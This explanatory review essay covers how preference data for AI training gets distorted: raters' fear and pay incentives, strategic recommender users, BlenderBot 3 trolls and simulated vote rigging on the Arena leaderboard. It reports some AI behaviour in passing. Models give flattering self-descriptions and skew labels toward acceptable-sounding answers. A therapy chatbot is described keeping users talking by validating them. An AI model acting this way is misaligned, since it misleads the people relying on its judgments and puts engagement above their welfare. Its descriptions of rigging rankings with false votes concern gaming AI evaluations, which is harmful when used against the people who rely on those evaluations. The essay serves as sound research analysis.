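The evidence is strongest for political questions, since the largest average bias in the list experiments was in support for authoritarian regimes. A rater under such a regime who has to judge two answers about its leader faces much the same problem as those survey respondents. In a freer country, the pressure is presumably weaker and more likely to come from colleagues or the employer than from the police.

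Fear of reviewers can distort judgments of harm because a rater looks worse for wrongly approving an answer than for wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a chatbot gives accurate advice on taking a recreational drug more safely, and the rater thinks the guidelines allow it. If a reviewer disagrees with the rater's decision, the rater looks reckless for having approved the answer but careful for having rejected it. A nervous contractor will therefore reject borderline answers, and the model will learn to refuse too often. This follows from how the job works, though no survey has tested it directly.

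The evidence on whether people hide prejudice is mixed. The list experiments suggest that they barely do. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, used another indirect method and found that people do express it. They asked about 500 Germans to imagine being a landlord and to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite various applicants to a viewing. The descriptions varied job, hobby, family, gender and sexual orientation together, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. Transgender applicants scored about 0.2 points lower than otherwise similar cisgender men, and gay applicants scored about 0.1 points lower than straight ones.

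Comparing two long chatbot answers may similarly let raters act on their views without openly stating them. The answers differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in what they imply about a minority, so a rater can favour either without appearing to make a statement about that minority. A form that asks outright whether an answer is offensive to transgender people takes away that privacy. Which form gives better training data depends on what the company wants, since the more private comparison would also let more prejudice into the reward model.

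Whether a piece of code runs is hardly a sensitive question, because the rater and the reviewer can both run it and neither gains from a false answer. Arithmetic and the format of a reply are similar. A rater who can't read the code may be ashamed to say so and may guess instead, but the company can fix that by running the code itself.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw nearly the same boundary for a different reason. They expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and less stable ones on political neutrality, harm and appropriateness, where some raters may have no settled view. This overlap makes the two problems hard to tell apart in a dataset. A rater without a firm opinion has little reason to resist a hint about the expected answer, and may follow it without feeling dishonest.

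### What paid raters stand to gain or lose

Raters who follow the company's written guidelines are doing honest work. But a rater has a reason to answer dishonestly if they think the guidelines favour answer A and expect the reviewer to choose B.

Companies commonly check raters against one another or against an answer key. OpenAI's screening test for its InstructGPT contractors measured how closely applicants agreed with the researchers in ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. These checks catch people who click at random, but they also reward people for guessing what others will say.

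Suppose that 70% of raters prefer B and 30% prefer A, and that each earns a bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers A will match about 30% of the time by saying so, and at least 70% of the time by choosing B. If half of A's supporters switch, the split moves from 70–30 to 85–15, and the gap between the fitted scores doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. The model then learns that B is much better, even though the raters were divided.

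The company would see this as an improvement, because two honest raters would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while after the switch they would agree about 75% of the time. The result can be worse if raters misjudge their colleagues. When most raters privately prefer a frank answer but each believes the others want a cautious one, a bonus for agreement can produce a large majority for the cautious answer. Some payment schemes are designed to reward truthful reports instead of popular ones.

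Working conditions may also push many raters in the same direction without any of them intending it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes which answers people prefer. They treat the recorded preference as an average over the states that raters were in:

P(recorded choice of A) = the sum, over all states, of (share of labels from that state) × P(choice of A in that state)

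Suppose rested raters choose a measured reply over an instantly soothing one 65% of the time, but exhausted raters only 45% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from exhausted raters, the recorded preference is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 45%, or 57%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will make the company more certain of the 57% figure but won't move it closer to 65%. Agreement checks won't help either, because exhausted raters agree with one another.

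An exhausted rater who sincerely prefers the soothing reply is reporting honestly. But the same pressures can also produce misreports, when a rater knows another reply is better but is too hurried or too anxious about the next check to say so. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but do not measure how common the problem is. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material. Some may also rank chatbot answers for the same vendor, but outsiders cannot check because the datasets available to researchers usually leave out workload, breaks and time on task.

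Speed targets also tempt raters to skim. Reading two 600-word answers takes about five minutes at an ordinary pace. A rater who earns a dollar per comparison makes $12 an hour by reading both, and $60 an hour by spending one minute on each task and choosing the answer that looks more thorough. Time logs reveal the most obvious cases, but a rater can leave the page open while doing something else.

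Asking an AI model for the verdict is faster still. In the best-known estimate of this shortcut, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke data and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. That figure is now dated, and it concerns writing, where a model saves a lot of effort and leaves traces in the text. A click on A or B leaves no such trace, so the same method cannot show how many raters of chatbot answers let another chatbot decide. When they do, the company paying for a human opinion gets that of an unknown model instead.

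### Would model raters avoid the problem?

AI models already stand in for some human raters, and their ratings can also lean towards what sounds respectable, because developers have trained them, partly on human feedback, to give acceptable answers. Having no wages to protect or colleagues to impress seems an advantage on sensitive subjects, but this training can skew a model's ratings even if the model has no private opinion to hide.

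In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for this tendency in three small open models (seven billion parameters each) that labelled tweets. On abortion, the human labels put 67.5% of the tweets in the "against" category. Zephyr put only 27.9% there, and Mistral and Qwen 43.9% each. All three mislabelled opponents of abortion as neutral, so a researcher who relied on them would have greatly underestimated how one-sided opinion was.

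The models erred in opposite directions on hostile language. Zephyr labelled 73% of the offensive tweets harmless, whereas Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless tweets in another set as hate speech. Kotte tried telling the models to attend to safety, to act only as a labelling function or to reason before answering. No instruction worked in every case. Reasoning raised Mistral's count of abortion opponents to 53.9%, the best result of all, but the safety instruction cut it to 37.1%.

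Zephyr missed about 68 hateful tweets out of 500 in the hate speech test and wrongly flagged about 68 others. Because these errors cancelled out, it classed 43% of the tweets as hateful, the same share as the human labels, and a company that checked only the total would have approved it.

Kotte attributes these errors to social desirability, but the audit cannot establish that. A weak model may also choose "neutral" because it fails to understand a sarcastic tweet about abortion. And if both excessive leniency and excessive severity count as social desirability, almost any mistake on a sensitive subject qualifies. The three models also differ in too many ways to show which part of their training was responsible, and they are far less capable than current leading models.

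Weeber and colleagues offer a better test of the cause by having several models rate their imaginary rental applicants before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The untuned version of Llama, with 70 billion parameters, marked transgender applicants down by about 0.2 points, just as the German respondents had, while the tuned version marked them up slightly. The tuned models often favoured groups that people marked down, but tuning cannot be the whole explanation, since an untuned Mistral model already favoured transgender applicants.

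The same models still showed stereotypes in less direct tasks. When a question gave too little information to answer, they tended to guess in line with the stereotype. The tuned Llama model did this only slightly on race and gender identity, scoring below 2 on a scale where zero means no preference, but it scored 32 on age. Weeber and colleagues' best guess is that the scores differ because training taught the model the acceptable answer on widely discussed subjects but not on others, though they did not examine the training itself.

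If such a model were used as a rater, it would probably favour the more acceptable-sounding answer on the same subjects where human contractors feel pressure to do so. It would also do this in every label it produced, whereas human raters differ in how much they care about approval.

The format of a question affects how both models and people answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), nine models gave strongly flattering descriptions of themselves on a personality questionnaire that used rating scales. The effect shrank substantially when they had to choose between two statements that sounded equally good. Most reward models already learn from choices between two answers, but developers do not usually match those answers for how respectable they sound. When one answer is frank and the other is safe, a model or a person can easily pick the one that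 looks better.

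## Do users of recommender systems act so as to train the algorithm?

Many users do. People in a music experiment rated more songs when researchers told them that the system learned from ratings, or promised them recommendations at the end. In three surveys, about half to two thirds of respondents described liking, skipping or ignoring things to change what they saw next.

These users care about how the system will respond to their clicks, unlike raters who fear a reviewer or want to look decent. All of this evidence comes from recommender systems such as TikTok and music players, where a click can change the same person's next recommendations. A chatbot rating seldom changes the responses that the rater later gets, so the findings apply only partly to chatbots.

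### Naive and strategic users

Developers of recommender systems usually assume that a like depends only on the item. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call a user who fits this assumption naive. The platform shows an item Z, the user gives a response B, such as watching, skipping or clicking "like", and gets an amount of enjoyment U(Z, B). A naive user picks whatever is most enjoyable now. A strategic user also counts what the response will do to later recommendations. For a series of T recommendations, the two rules are:

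Naive: choose the B that maximises U(Z, B)

Strategic: choose the way of responding that maximises the expected total U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

If T is 1, the rules are the same, because there is no later recommendation to influence.

A viewer might enjoy a cat video but expect that watching it will fill their feed with cats. Suppose a cat video is worth 2 points of enjoyment, any other video is worth 3 and skipping is worth nothing. Over T videos, a viewer who watches the first cat video sees only cats and gets 2T points, while one who skips it sees only other videos afterwards and gets 3(T − 1). Watching is better over two videos (4 points to 3), but skipping is better over ten (27 to 20). A strategic viewer who plans to stay for a while therefore skips a video they would have liked, and the platform records a lack of interest in cats.

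How the viewer hides this interest depends on what they believe the platform measures, even if that belief is wrong. If they think only likes count, they can watch the whole cat video without liking it, but if they think viewing time counts, they have to stop watching early.

A naive user would behave the same way whatever they believed about the algorithm and whether more recommendations were coming or not, so researchers can test for strategic behaviour by changing only those two things.

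### The music-player experiment

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran this test with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in very unusual ways. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump ahead within them.

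Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the researchers were testing an algorithm for discovering music and would ask for feedback on its personal recommendations at the end. The other half read that the study would learn what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second, a third were told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest received no new information.

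The player chose every song in these sessions at random, whatever the participants did, so differences between the groups couldn't come from one group hearing better music.

People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. The table shows the effect of each description compared with no description, and the effect of promising recommendations compared with not promising them.

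| Behaviour | Told that likes matter | Told that listening time matters | Promised recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear effect | No clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear effect | No clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | No clear effect | No clear effect | Shorter |
| Variation in listening time | Slightly smaller (p = 0.06) | Slightly larger (p = 0.06) | Smaller |

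The results for listening time are weak. Someone who wants to signal their taste through listening time should stay longer on songs they like and leave songs they dislike sooner, so their listening time should vary more between songs. It varied more among participants who were told that listening time mattered, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It varied less among participants who were promised recommendations, because they moved through all the songs quickly.

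Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted, a problem known as experimenter demand. Telling people that an algorithm relies on likes comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose and could hardly guess what the other group had read. The promise of recommendations increased clicks on controls such as "pause" and "back", which the instructions never mentioned. People who were told about listening time gave fewer ratings, which their instructions also didn't mention.

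These are good arguments against simple obedience, but participants may just have been more interested in the task. A person who expects personal recommendations may pay more attention and click more on everything, without planning to influence the recommendations. If participants were tailoring their signals, the descriptions of the algorithm should have had the strongest effect on those who stood to receive recommendations. The researchers looked for this pattern and found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people already firmly believed that likes count most, which is plausible but untested.

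Regular users of music services responded to the promise with 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for occasional users. This fits the theory, since regular users presumably care more about good recommendations, although they may also have been more at ease with the player. Age made less difference than the researchers expected. Participants under 35 responded mainly by skipping more songs, while older participants mainly gave more ratings and used the other controls more.

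The experiment shows that the amount of feedback depends on what people believe about the algorithm, but not how much of the feedback was false. The main measure added likes and dislikes together, and nobody knows which songs the participants enjoyed. Someone who honestly rated 12 songs instead of eight would look just as strategic as someone who added four false ratings to eight honest ones.

### What users say they do

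Some participants did describe misreporting their preferences. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another played music they disliked to mislead the system. Others opened links from friends in a separate account, or looked at embarrassing things in a private browser window.

Cen and colleagues asked all participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described strategic behaviour on the services they normally use, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough, partly because the question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it. ChatGPT also sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is the average across them, with a standard deviation of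 19 points.

Two other surveys found somewhat higher shares. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and nearly 60% said they did something to shape their feed. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes a survey of 100 users of various platforms, in which 68 had deliberately interacted with something to influence their own recommendations and 62 had deliberately avoided something.

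People who answer surveys for money online probably know more about algorithms than most users do. These surveys also count someone who once ignored a video on purpose the same as someone who does it every day, so a figure of 60% is a poor guide to the share of a platform's data that is strategic.

Haupt and colleagues also asked what people would do if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing. Ten of the 100 would watch things they currently avoided, such as embarrassing or risky videos. Nine would watch things they liked but did not want filling their feed, and another nine would explore more. Most of the rest would change nothing, and 14 of them explained that unrecorded viewing would make their recommendations worse. In this small sample, concern about being associated with a video suppressed viewing about as often as concern about the feed did, and a platform would see the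 same skipped video in both cases.

### Why unusual tastes can lead to more distortion

People whose tastes differ from the majority's have more reason to steer a recommender. If it assumes that a new user is like everyone else, majority users get good suggestions without any effort, but minority users first have to behave in a way that sets them apart.

Haupt and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which one side acts to reveal something about itself to the other. The platform first announces how it will turn viewing habits into recommendations. New users then see a random mix of videos and choose what to watch. Finally, the platform classifies each user and recommends one type of video from then on.

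The paper's worked example has three types of video. Majority users like one type and minority users like another, but nearly everyone enjoys the third, mainstream type. Users care twice as much about the later recommendations as about the first phase. Majority users watch what they like. Minority users skip every mainstream video, even ones they would enjoy, because watching them could get them classified as majority users. They also watch everything made for their own group, including videos they dislike.

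The platform then treats minority users as if they love everything in their niche and have no interest in the mainstream. In the researchers' words, these users behave "more stereotypically than their actual identity". No member of the group gains by stopping alone, but each would do at least as well if the others stopped exaggerating, because the platform would then learn what the group really watches and could recognise a member more easily.

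The distortion occurs in this model even though the platform has the same goal as its users, because users must choose between enjoying a video now and sending a clear signal. If most people like mainstream videos nearly as much as their favourites, the platform could recommend only mainstream videos and lose little, and users would then have no reason to misrepresent their tastes.

Haupt and colleagues propose three less drastic remedies. The platform could give minority tastes extra weight, announce that mainstream viewing will not affect recommendations, or start new users on videos that are both enjoyable and informative. Each has a drawback. For example, if the platform gives minority tastes extra weight, it will misclassify more majority users.

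The model also assumes that users know exactly how the platform works, but real users guess. Asked which of several videos they would watch to see less make-up content, most survey respondents chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of the respondents explained such choices by what men and women traditionally watch. Users who try to correct a recommender may therefore train it on their own stereotypes.

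### Users who steer other people's recommendations

Some people also try to influence what others see. In Fedorova and colleagues' survey, 32 of the 100 respondents had interacted with something, or avoided it, for this reason. Those who had interacted mostly wanted to promote creators they liked or supported. Those who had avoided posts gave more varied reasons. One had refused to like or comment on a sensational news story to avoid spreading misinformation.

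A single click of this kind does little, so users organise. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have encouraged one another to engage with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such a campaign should work.

Many recommenders predict a person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. Their data is in effect a huge, mostly empty grid, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The recommender fills in the empty cells using only the strongest patterns in the grid. A small group of readers with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, so the recommender may ignore that pattern and offer the group bestsellers. If enough readers from the majority also rate the group's favourite book highly, the pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep.

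The campaigners have to rate the niche book high enough to change the recommendations, but not above their real favourites, because the recommender would then start offering it to them. Within these limits, the niche readers get better recommendations and the campaigners' own get no worse, if the two groups' tastes are different enough and the campaign is large enough. The platform also gains, whether it values accuracy or engagement, even though the campaigners mean to protest against it.

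The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using the records of about 85,000 readers on the book site Goodreads. They then altered the records as if 80% of the readers of popular books had joined a campaign for ten little-known titles. Each simulated campaigner added one of these titles to their shelf and interacted at least once with the target authors' earlier books.

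For each test reader who really had shelved one of the ten titles, the model had to pick two of four books. The ordinary model picked the little-known title in 47 of 149 cases. A model trained on the mildest version of the campaign picked it in 145. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but ten obscure titles would rarely come up in the overall test, so it is unclear whether the campaign-trained model would also recommend them to readers who don't want them.

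No real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work as well but did not test any. Although the study is a simulation, it comes closer to chatbot training than the other studies here, because insincere behaviour by one group changed what a language model recommended to another. However, the model learned by imitating readers' shelves and had no reward model.

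### When strategic feedback helps the system

A strategic click can be more useful to a recommender than a naive one. The 2023 paper by Cen and colleagues gives the example of a film service that sorts users into only three types: those who watch horror, those who watch comedy and those who watch anything. One viewer likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If this viewer clicks on everything they like, the service puts them in the last group and offers equal numbers of horror films and comedies, so they enjoy half of what they see (0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 1/5).

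Suppose instead that the viewer ignores all comedies, even the good ones. The service now offers 99% horror, and the viewer likes about 79% of the films on offer. The service also gets more clicks. The viewer has misrepresented their taste in comedies to make up for the service's crude categories.

Promising listeners recommendations in the music experiment also led them to give more feedback. If a listener who would have rated eight songs honestly now rates 12, one of them falsely, the system gets 11 honest ratings instead of eight. Even the false rating may help. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to the Blink-182 song they hated misled the system about that song but correctly indicated that they wanted punk.

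These benefits depend on the system staying the same. If the film service later decides to show less horror because some of it is toxic, it will infer from its records that this viewer never clicks on comedies and predict a large loss of clicks. But the viewer might start clicking on the comedies they had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can expect a change to reduce its clicks when the change would increase them. Giving the service more detailed user types can also backfire, because the viewer may lose the means of steering its recommendations.

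Tests of new algorithms can mislead in the same way. If users dislike a new version, they may try to correct it by pressing "like" more often on the few good items. A company that counts likes would then conclude that the new version is better.

Behaviour with a temporary cause can have lasting effects once a recommender has learned from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a real platform, where a temporary campaign to promote a social good changed what users engaged with. The users weren't trying to train the recommender, but it learned from their response as if the response reflected lasting tastes, and engagement on the platform remained higher after the campaign ended.

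A platform is unlikely to solve the problem just by waiting months to use new data in the hope that users will stop thinking about the consequences. Cen and colleagues argue that people have only a general sense that their clicks shape what they see, and don't much care when the effect occurs.

### How far this applies to chatbots

None of these studies measured strategic ratings of a chatbot, where the incentives differ in several ways, most importantly in who benefits. A like on a music service can change the same listener's next songs, whereas a chatbot company typically pools a thumbs-down with many other ratings and may use them, perhaps months later, to train a model for everyone. In a pool of a million ratings, one false vote will almost never change the answers the voter gets. The later part of the sum in the formal model is therefore nearly the same whatever the user clicks, so a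 well-informed, self-interested user has little reason to misreport.

Chatbot users also have an easier way to get what they want. Someone who wants shorter answers can ask for them and usually gets them at once, whereas a TikTok viewer who is tired of cat videos can do little except skip them or press a button.

Both arguments assume that users know how chatbots learn, but participants in the music experiment changed their behaviour even though the player chose songs at random. A person who wrongly believes that each thumbs-down retrains their own chatbot may therefore mark down an adequate answer just as readily as a listener skips a song. A survey could measure how common this belief is among chatbot users.

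False ratings would probably do more harm in a chatbot's training data than in a personal playlist. A listener who praises a punk song they hate in order to hear more punk may at least get more of it. A reward model treats a thumbs-up as a sign that the answer was good, and it uses what it learns to score answers to other people's questions. If a user praises a poor answer because it was short, the model may learn that its content was good. Other people may then get worse answers, while the user gains almost nothing.

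Chatbot ratings mostly affect other people, so users who want to influence others have more reason to misreport than users who only want better answers for themselves. A single vote has little effect, but a group can have more by acting together, as the book readers tried to do. Some people have manipulated chatbot votes for other reasons, including commercial ones.

Paid raters have even less reason to steer a model for their own benefit, since they may never use the finished product.

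### What memory and personalisation change

When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations or adapts to each user, its users' incentives become more like those of people using a recommender. What they say can affect the answers they get later, so they again have a reason to consider future answers as well as the current one. If the company also uses a person's ratings to adjust that person's answers, a false thumbs-down could benefit them directly.

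Users of such a chatbot might distort what they type more than how they rate. Someone who asks about a friend's illness may not want health advice for the next month, just as people avoid opening a friend's YouTube link in their main account. They could use a temporary chat or a second account, or not ask at all. The training data would then miss some of the person's real interests, as it does when people fear being watched. Researchers could not separate that fear from the wish to control later answers by asking whether users would type the question if the chatbot forgot it immediately, because forgetting removes both the record and its effect on later answers.

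Personalisation could also make honest feedback more common. Most chatbot answers currently get no rating, but users who see that a rating improves the next answer have a reason to give one, as the music experiment suggests. These extra ratings would more likely be honest if the system let users ask for more of something without rating its quality. For example, a listener with a "more punk" button would not need to rate a bad punk song highly to hear more punk.

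Steering an algorithm through behaviour alone is much harder, especially when the system aims to keep people engaged. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to engage with content but impulsively how long to continue. The algorithm chooses between tempting content, which holds people longer, and rewarding content, which they value more. If tempting content holds a user for 20 minutes on average and rewarding content for ten, the user has to refuse tempting content more than half the time before offering rewarding content produces more engagement.

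A user who refuses gives up some enjoyment each time. Shirali proves that refusing benefits only users who look far enough ahead. The others end up with what suits the algorithm. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even when this delays their progress. A client who wanted to be challenged would have to keep turning down the validating replies, and few people in distress are likely to plan that.

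A small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. The result is purely theoretical, but it gives some support for using explicit ratings. A thumbs-down on a pleasant but useless conversation is strategic in Shirali's sense, because the user makes an effort now to get better answers later. It is also an honest judgment, and it measures the conversation's value more accurately than the time the user spent talking.

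## Who games chatbot ratings, and what do they gain?

Companies that build AI models have the clearest motive, because a high rank on a public voting site brings publicity and customers. In simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand false votes can raise a model several places. Nobody has shown that a company faked votes on a live site, although some have improved their chances of ranking high by other means. Pranksters have abused chatbots, but much of their feedback seems to have been sincere.

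People who game chatbot ratings mostly want to change what others see or believe, unlike the music listeners, who wanted better songs for themselves. The evidence on pranksters comes from real chatbot feedback that Meta used for training. The studies of voting sites start with real votes on chatbot answers but simulate the false votes.

### Trolls in the BlenderBot 3 data

In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, on a public website. Adults in the United States could talk to it, mark its messages with a thumbs up or down, and give a reason for each thumbs-down. Meta later released more than 353,000 conversations from users who agreed to share them, with over 155,000 pieces of feedback. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half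 months. About 31% of users rated at least one message, and together they rated about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages. Users of Meta's later assistant give a heart to far fewer, one message in a thousand.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages. This rule classed 60,128 conversations, or 26%, as adversarial. Xu and colleagues round this to 30% and describe it as a share of participants, but one troll can hold many conversations, so the share of people may be quite different. The cut-off is also rather arbitrary, as they acknowledge. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, a single flagged message was enough.

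Meta checked the ratings by paying crowdworkers to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages, with three people voting on each. The table shows how often the crowdworkers called a message good, depending on what the original user had done.

| User's rating of the message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
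| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

The messages that trolls liked were slightly better than the ones they ignored, which is the opposite of what backwards rating would produce. But a thumbs-up carried less information in adversarial conversations, where 19% of liked messages were bad, compared with 23% of unrated ones. In standard conversations, the figures were 8% and 15%. Complaints that a message was off topic or made no sense were, if anything, more accurate in the adversarial group. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was genuine.

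The trolls also rated fewer of the chatbot's messages, reacting to about 3% of them compared with 5% in standard conversations, so they supplied only about a fifth of all ratings. They misbehaved mostly in what they typed. The crowdworkers judged 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 5% in the others. This makes sense if the trolls wanted amusement, because provoking the chatbot gets an immediate reply, while rating a message produces nothing amusing.

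Removing unreliable raters helped only a little. A reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 80.7% of test messages. This rose to 82.0% after an algorithm dropped users whose ratings looked too noisy or hostile. Training on the crowdworkers' own judgments gave 88.8%, with only a quarter as many ratings. The comparison favours the crowdworkers' data because the test treated their judgments as correct, but it suggests that trolls were a minor reason for the weakness of the users' ratings.

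However, the study sorted people by how offensively they talked, so it would have classed a polite user who rated dishonestly as standard. BlenderBot 3 was also a free research demonstration, and nobody stood to make money from its ratings.

### What a place in the rankings is worth

Money is at stake on Arena, the best-known site that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one before the site reveals their names. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns these votes into a ranking. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

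Model makers advertise their leaderboard ranks. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, mention that Google's chief scientist cited a high Arena rank as proof that a new model had succeeded. A good rank can influence which model customers choose and which company investors fund. A company's employees and admirers therefore have a reason to vote for its model even when the other answer is better.

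People with no connection to an AI company can also profit, by betting on the ranking. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a contract on the betting site Polymarket that will pay out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. A bettor who casts false votes needs them to stay in the count only until the market settles. An earlier contract, on whether Elon Musk's company xAI would lead at the end of November 2025, drew a modest $514,000 in trades from 1,302 traders, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November*.

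Bettors may already have manipulated a music chart. In June 2026 a burst of plays took a song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart, and a betting site paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved the song down to fourth. Castle notes that there is no public proof that a bettor was behind the artificial plays.

A claim about Arena is equally unproven. In an online post that was later taken down, an anonymous bettor claimed to have manipulated the votes and made $10,000 or more. The site's operators replied that their defences can discard such votes without the voter noticing. The bettor may therefore have won by luck without moving the ranking, but outsiders cannot tell.

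### How far false votes move a model

Researchers have mostly avoided tampering with the live rankings. Instead, they take votes the site has published, add or change some, and recalculate the rankings.

| Study | False votes | Effect on the favoured model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2024) | 10% of 55,000 | Three models each rose at least four places |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | 322 added to 1.7 million | From fifth to fourth |
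| Huang and colleagues (2025) | 696 added to 1.7 million | From second to first |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | 3,127 added to 1.7 million | From fifth to first |
| Min and colleagues (2025) | 20,000 added to 1.7 million | About ten places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues (2026) | Under 2,000, with 100,000 real votes | Two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues (2026) | Up to 10,000, with 100,000 real votes | Up to 20 places |

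The figures in the second to fourth rows come from Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They understate the work involved, because they count only votes on comparisons that include the favoured model. The site picks which models to compare, so a cheat must also go through many comparisons in which that model doesn't appear. Getting from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 comparisons. Less popular models were easier to move because they had fewer real votes. Moving the model in 129th place up four places took only 381 votes.

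Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a cheat can use the other comparisons as well, because every vote shifts the leaderboard a little. A few hundred votes could then be enough to improve a model's rank. The average gain of ten places in the table is for a cheat who always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the gain was three to five places.

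Most of these numbers describe small or old sets of votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 votes on 55 models, similar in size to Arena's specialised rankings for tasks such as coding. They found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in line with the total. In their data, 2,000 false votes raised a model two or three places, so the same gain would take about 100,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes. A company could perhaps afford that many, but they would be harder to hide.

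How easily a model's rank can be changed depends on the gaps between neighbouring models' scores as well as the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that a model just below a tight cluster of rivals moves most easily, since a small gain in score carries it past several of them. Scores at the top can be just as close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives the number as two votes out of 57,477. The researchers chose those two votes with hindsight, which a cheat can't do. Still, when the leaders are that close, a rank of first or second is very weak evidence of quality, whether or not anybody has cheated.

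Careless voters can do similar damage. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of their three models moved five places, one up and the other down. Nobody knows what share of Arena's visitors vote carelessly. On an open-ended question, a random vote, a rigged vote and an unusual but honest opinion can all look the same.

### Gaming the rankings with honest votes

A model's supporters can raise its ranking without casting false votes. They can ask the kinds of questions it handles unusually well, then vote sincerely for the better answer. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding real past votes on questions in a single language. The largest gain was 15 places, when extra questions in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th. As few as 500 extra questions changed some models' rankings. Each vote is honest, but together they heavily over-represent some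 topics, which is the opposite of what selective silence does.

A company can also enter extra models that lose to its favourite but beat its rivals. In the simulation, adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted the favourite by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Combining extra models with favourable questions raised one model by 45 places in a table of 55, but only nine models gained more than ten. Fleisig and colleagues did not test either method on a live ranking, and have no evidence that a company has deliberately used them.

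Model makers have, however, tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, estimated by simulation that choosing the best of ten versions could add about 100 points to a model's score. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. The voters are sincere, but the version the company keeps did best partly through luck. According to a passage Willison quotes from the study, only a few companies seemed to have this opportunity, and they disclosed it selectively. Willison also notes that the version of Llama 4 that scored very well on the site differed from the one Meta released.

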